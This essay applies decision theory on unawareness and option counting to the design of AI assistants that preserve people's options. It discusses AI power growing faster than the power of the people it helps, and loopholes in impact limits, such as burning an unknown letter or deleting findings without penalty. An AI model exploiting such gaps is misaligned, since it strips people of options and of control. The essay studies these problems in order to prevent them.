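You can't tell from the formula which tastes a person has in mind. Suppose Ruth ranks menus by Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, so she always prefers the longer one. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) shows that two very different lists of tastes both produce this preference.

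| Dish | Enjoyment under three tastes, first list | Enjoyment under three tastes, second list |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Stew | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Pie | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

On both lists, any two dishes are worth 5 and all three are worth 6, but a single dish is worth 4 on the first list and 3 on the second. Dekel and colleagues distinguish the lists by adding lotteries to the menus. Suppose one menu offers soup or a coin toss between stew and pie, and a second menu offers the same options plus a coin toss between soup and stew. The extra option is worth nothing on the first list but half a point on the second, so Ruth's choice between the two menus would show which list describes her better.

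Dekel and colleagues interpret the theory as a way to deal with events that people can't foresee. In their words, it replaces "unforeseen external possibilities with foreseen payoff possibilities". Ruth may have no idea what could make the wild hillside valuable, but she can still allow for wanting to keep it one day. They don't take a position on whether someone who reasons like this has truly failed to foresee anything.

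Options still have to be on the list for capability-based power. The list can include "leave the hillside wild", and choosing that protects the grass before anyone has found it. It can't include the new way of sharing the heating bill, because nobody has thought of it, but it can include "change the rules later in any way we like", which covers it. Designers could therefore protect many undiscovered options by adding broad goals like these.

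### Why is unawareness harder than uncertainty?

If Ruth has never thought of looking for another way in, no broad goal will protect the hatch behind her wallpaper. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, explains how bets can distinguish unawareness from certainty. If Ruth were certain that there is no hatch, she would bet everything she owns that there isn't one. If she has never thought of hatches, she has no opinion about whether one exists, and she acts as if neither side of the bet mattered.

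Bayes' rule can't introduce a new possibility, because it works by ruling possibilities out and sharing their probability among the rest. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) develops a theory of how beliefs change when the set of possibilities grows. It constructs each possible state of the world from actions and consequences, so that a state specifies what every action would lead to.

Suppose Ruth knows two herbal teas, and each may cure her headache or do nothing. That makes four states. If it occurs to her that a tea could also make her sleepy, each tea has three possible consequences, which makes nine states. If she instead hears of a third tea, there are eight states, because each of the original four splits into two.

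Karni and Vierø also cover connections that people had ruled out or never suspected. In their example, doctors during the French attempt to build the Panama Canal stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. People could physically have emptied the bowls from the first day, but nobody could deliberately use this to prevent yellow fever until people understood how the disease spreads.

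In their theory, people don't change how they rank familiar gambles when they become aware of something new, and their preferences are otherwise consistent. It follows that the new possibility takes probability from all the old ones in proportion. For any two old states $s$ and $t$, with $\pi$ the old probabilities and $\pi'$ the new ones,

$$\frac{\pi'(s)}{\pi'(t)} = \frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(t)}$$

Suppose Ruth feels a draught in the kitchen and thinks there is a 60% chance it comes from the window and a 40% chance it comes from a crack in the wall. A neighbour mentions that old flats sometimes have hidden hatches. If she now gives a hatch a 10% chance, she should give the window 54% and the crack 36%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

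The rule doesn't determine how much probability the hatch should get. Giving the hatch 50%, the window 30% and the crack 20% would also follow the rule. Schipper also asks why Ruth should keep the old ratio, since she has just learned that the list it was based on was incomplete.

His example involves someone with slight doubts about her own probabilities. Suppose Ruth is 90% confident in one set of probabilities and 10% confident in another, and she acts on whichever set has the most support. After she hears about hatches, there may be ten equally plausible ways to extend the first set and only one way to extend the second. Each extension of the first then has 9% support, while the extension of the second has 10%. She therefore switches to the second, which changes the ratio between the probabilities she gives her old explanations.

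An assistant could use the rule to predict what Ruth will believe after it tells her about the hatch. But to decide what to protect, it would need to know how much weight to give a possibility before anyone has thought of it. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine and give such discoveries a likelihood and a value. In a simple version that Schipper describes, someone who has seen only red and blue balls come out of an urn can reserve a quarter of the probability for "a new colour", then split that quarter when a green ball turns up.

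Past experience can suggest how much to reserve for undiscovered options. If 1 in 500 plants studied so far has yielded a drug, a hillside with 100 unstudied species has about an 18% chance of yielding at least one, provided the unstudied species resemble the studied ones. No such record exists for a kind of discovery that has never happened.

### Counting what a person could learn

A count of *learnable options*, meaning outcomes that a person could learn about and then bring about on purpose, would fall between the physical and usable counts. No published option measure counts these, so the one below is the author's own. Its main idea comes from Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, whose simulated agent plans over combinations of what it can see and what it believes. In such a plan, reading a letter can be progress even though it moves nothing else in the room.

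Add Ruth's beliefs, and the possibilities that have occurred to her, to the state of the world. For each outcome $o$, suppose she wants $o$ and makes no slips. At each moment, she takes whichever step seems best to her then, out of the steps she has thought of, and picks at random among steps that seem equally good. Her ordinary routines continue, so she may also learn things by accident. Call this plan $\pi_o$. The weight of the outcome, and the score, are

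$$\ell_o(T) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\Pr(o \text{ within } T \text{ steps} \mid \pi_o, w)\big], \qquad \Lambda(T) = \log_2 \sum_o \ell_o(T)$$

The average is over the ways $w$ the world might have been arranged, such as the 10,000 possible codes for the study door. A lucky guess therefore earns little credit, because someone convinced that the code is her birthday would fail under nearly every other code. Otherwise, the score is close to capability-based power with $\zeta = 1$ and a person who never slips but is limited by what she knows at each moment.

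Suppose Ruth stands at the study door, where she has one try at the code. She knows that a letter from her landlord with the code in it is on the kitchen table. She needs four steps to walk to the kitchen, open the letter, walk back and type the code. This plan works whatever the code is, so at a horizon of four steps "open" has a weight of 1. "Shut" always has a weight of 1, so she scores $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. With only three steps, the best she could do is guess the code.

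Now suppose the letter is hidden in a pile of leaflets and she doesn't know the landlord has written to her. Four steps no longer help, because she hasn't thought of fetching the letter. But she sorts the pile every Saturday, and she has a 50% chance of noticing the letter and keeping it. If she leaves the keypad alone until then, her score at a one-week horizon is $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.58$ bits.

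| The letter | Learnable, four steps (bits) | Learnable, one week (bits) | Physical count (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth knows where it is | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is in the pile and she doesn't know about it | about 0 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Somebody has burned it | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |

With a one-week horizon, telling Ruth about the letter raises the measure by 0.42 bits, and burning the letter lowers it by 0.58. The measure therefore rewards the assistant for telling her about an option and penalises it for destroying one she doesn't know about, as the fifth and seventh tests require.

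The physical count does neither, because it is 1 bit in every row. It would fall if somebody bricked up the study door, but it doesn't protect the information Ruth needs to open the door. The modeller could include the letter in the state of the world, but the letter would then matter no more than any leaflet in the pile. Similarly, a physical count may protect a rare plant while giving the notebook that says where it grows no more weight than ordinary paper.

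People can also look for something without knowing what they will find. A botanist who wants a perennial corn can search where corn's wild relatives grow, so the Mexican grass would have had some weight in 1976. Ruth would never have found it by herself. To protect discoveries like this, an assistant would have to count what a whole community could learn, including scientists and anyone they might tell.

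### How far ahead should it look?

The result depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose Ruth has a 5% chance each year of hearing about her heating refund and claiming it. The refund's weight falls to zero if the council abolishes the scheme and rises to 100% if somebody tells her about it.

| Horizon | Weight lost if the council abolishes the refund | Weight gained if somebody tells her |
|---|---|---|
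| 1 year | 5% | 95% |
| 10 years | 40% | 60% |
| 50 years | 92% | 8% |

With a long horizon, the measure is close to the physical count, since an option that Ruth will probably find eventually counts almost in full today. The assistant then has little reason to tell her about it. With a short horizon, the assistant has a strong reason to tell her about options she hasn't found, but almost no reason to protect them. The two percentages always add up to 100, so no horizon makes both incentives strong.

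Discounting has the same effect, as it does in capability-based power. If each year of delay reduces the value by 5%, the refund's weight is about 49%.

Even with an unlimited horizon, the learnable count can stay below the physical count. If the code to the study appears nowhere and the keypad allows only one try, Ruth has no way to learn it. Some discoveries by AI systems may also be beyond human understanding. Heitzig and Potham imagine an assistant that does research and tells people its findings, some of which only the assistant can understand. They worry that the assistant's own power could then grow faster than the power of the people it helps.

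Suppose one of these findings is a way to make a vaccine in forty laboratory steps. People could physically carry out the steps, so a physical count includes the vaccine among their options as soon as the laboratory has the materials. The learnable count includes it only once somebody can follow the instructions. That person may still not understand why the vaccine works, so "have a vaccine" could be learnable even if "have a vaccine that we can check is safe" is not.

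If nobody could ever follow the instructions, the finding would have no weight at any horizon, and the assistant could delete it without penalty. Deleting it would be a mistake if the assistant has underestimated people, or if a later system could explain the finding better. Storing a file takes very few resources, so quasi-option value is a reason to keep it.

### Would two scores work better?

Since a single horizon can't serve both purposes, an assistant could keep two separate scores, one physical and one usable, and avoid any action that causes a large loss in either. This rule is also the author's own construction, although Heitzig and Potham mention using their measure of long-term human power as a limit on an assistant that pursues some other aim. If $P$ is the physical score, $U$ the usable score and $\varnothing$ the action of doing nothing, the assistant may take action $a$ only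 if

$$P(\varnothing) - P(a) \le \delta_P \quad \text{and} \quad U(\varnothing) - U(a) \le \delta_U$$

where designers choose the largest acceptable losses, $\delta_P$ and $\delta_U$.

| What the assistant does | Physical loss | Usable loss today | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughs a hillside that nobody has studied | Large | None | No |
| Replaces a door handle with a keypad and keeps the code | None | Large | No |
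| Burns a letter that Ruth doesn't know about | None | None | Yes |
| Tells Ruth the code | None | None | Yes |

The rule prevents an assistant from offsetting the loss of a hillside by teaching people new skills, which a single combined score would allow. But it doesn't protect the letter, which the learnable count did with a one-week horizon. It also gives the assistant no reason to tell Ruth the code, because it limits losses without rewarding gains. Designers would need to add a separate reward for raising the usable score.

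Heitzig and Potham warn that a limit of this kind may be impossible to satisfy. If a score must never fall below its starting value, a forest fire could break the limit whatever the assistant does. Comparing each action with doing nothing avoids this, since doing nothing always passes. But then the assistant may let the fire destroy a village because cutting a firebreak would wipe out a rare plant. Small losses can also add up. If each of 100 actions destroys 1% of what is left, only about 37% remains, so the limit has to apply to the total as well as to each action.

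The hardest part is choosing $\delta_P$. Suppose the physical score is relative reachability with $\gamma_r = 1$, and the state of the world is a long list of independent yes-or-no facts. An action that permanently settles one of these facts makes half of all states unreachable, so the loss is 0.5 for both the extinction of a species and the breaking of a particular egg. Any limit low enough to rule out the extinction therefore also rules out breaking the egg.

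A modeller could record only whether the kitchen has any eggs, which would make a broken egg replaceable. Somebody would then have to decide which other things are replaceable. Quasi-option value offers some guidance, because people have little left to learn by keeping an egg whole but may have a lot to learn from an unstudied plant.
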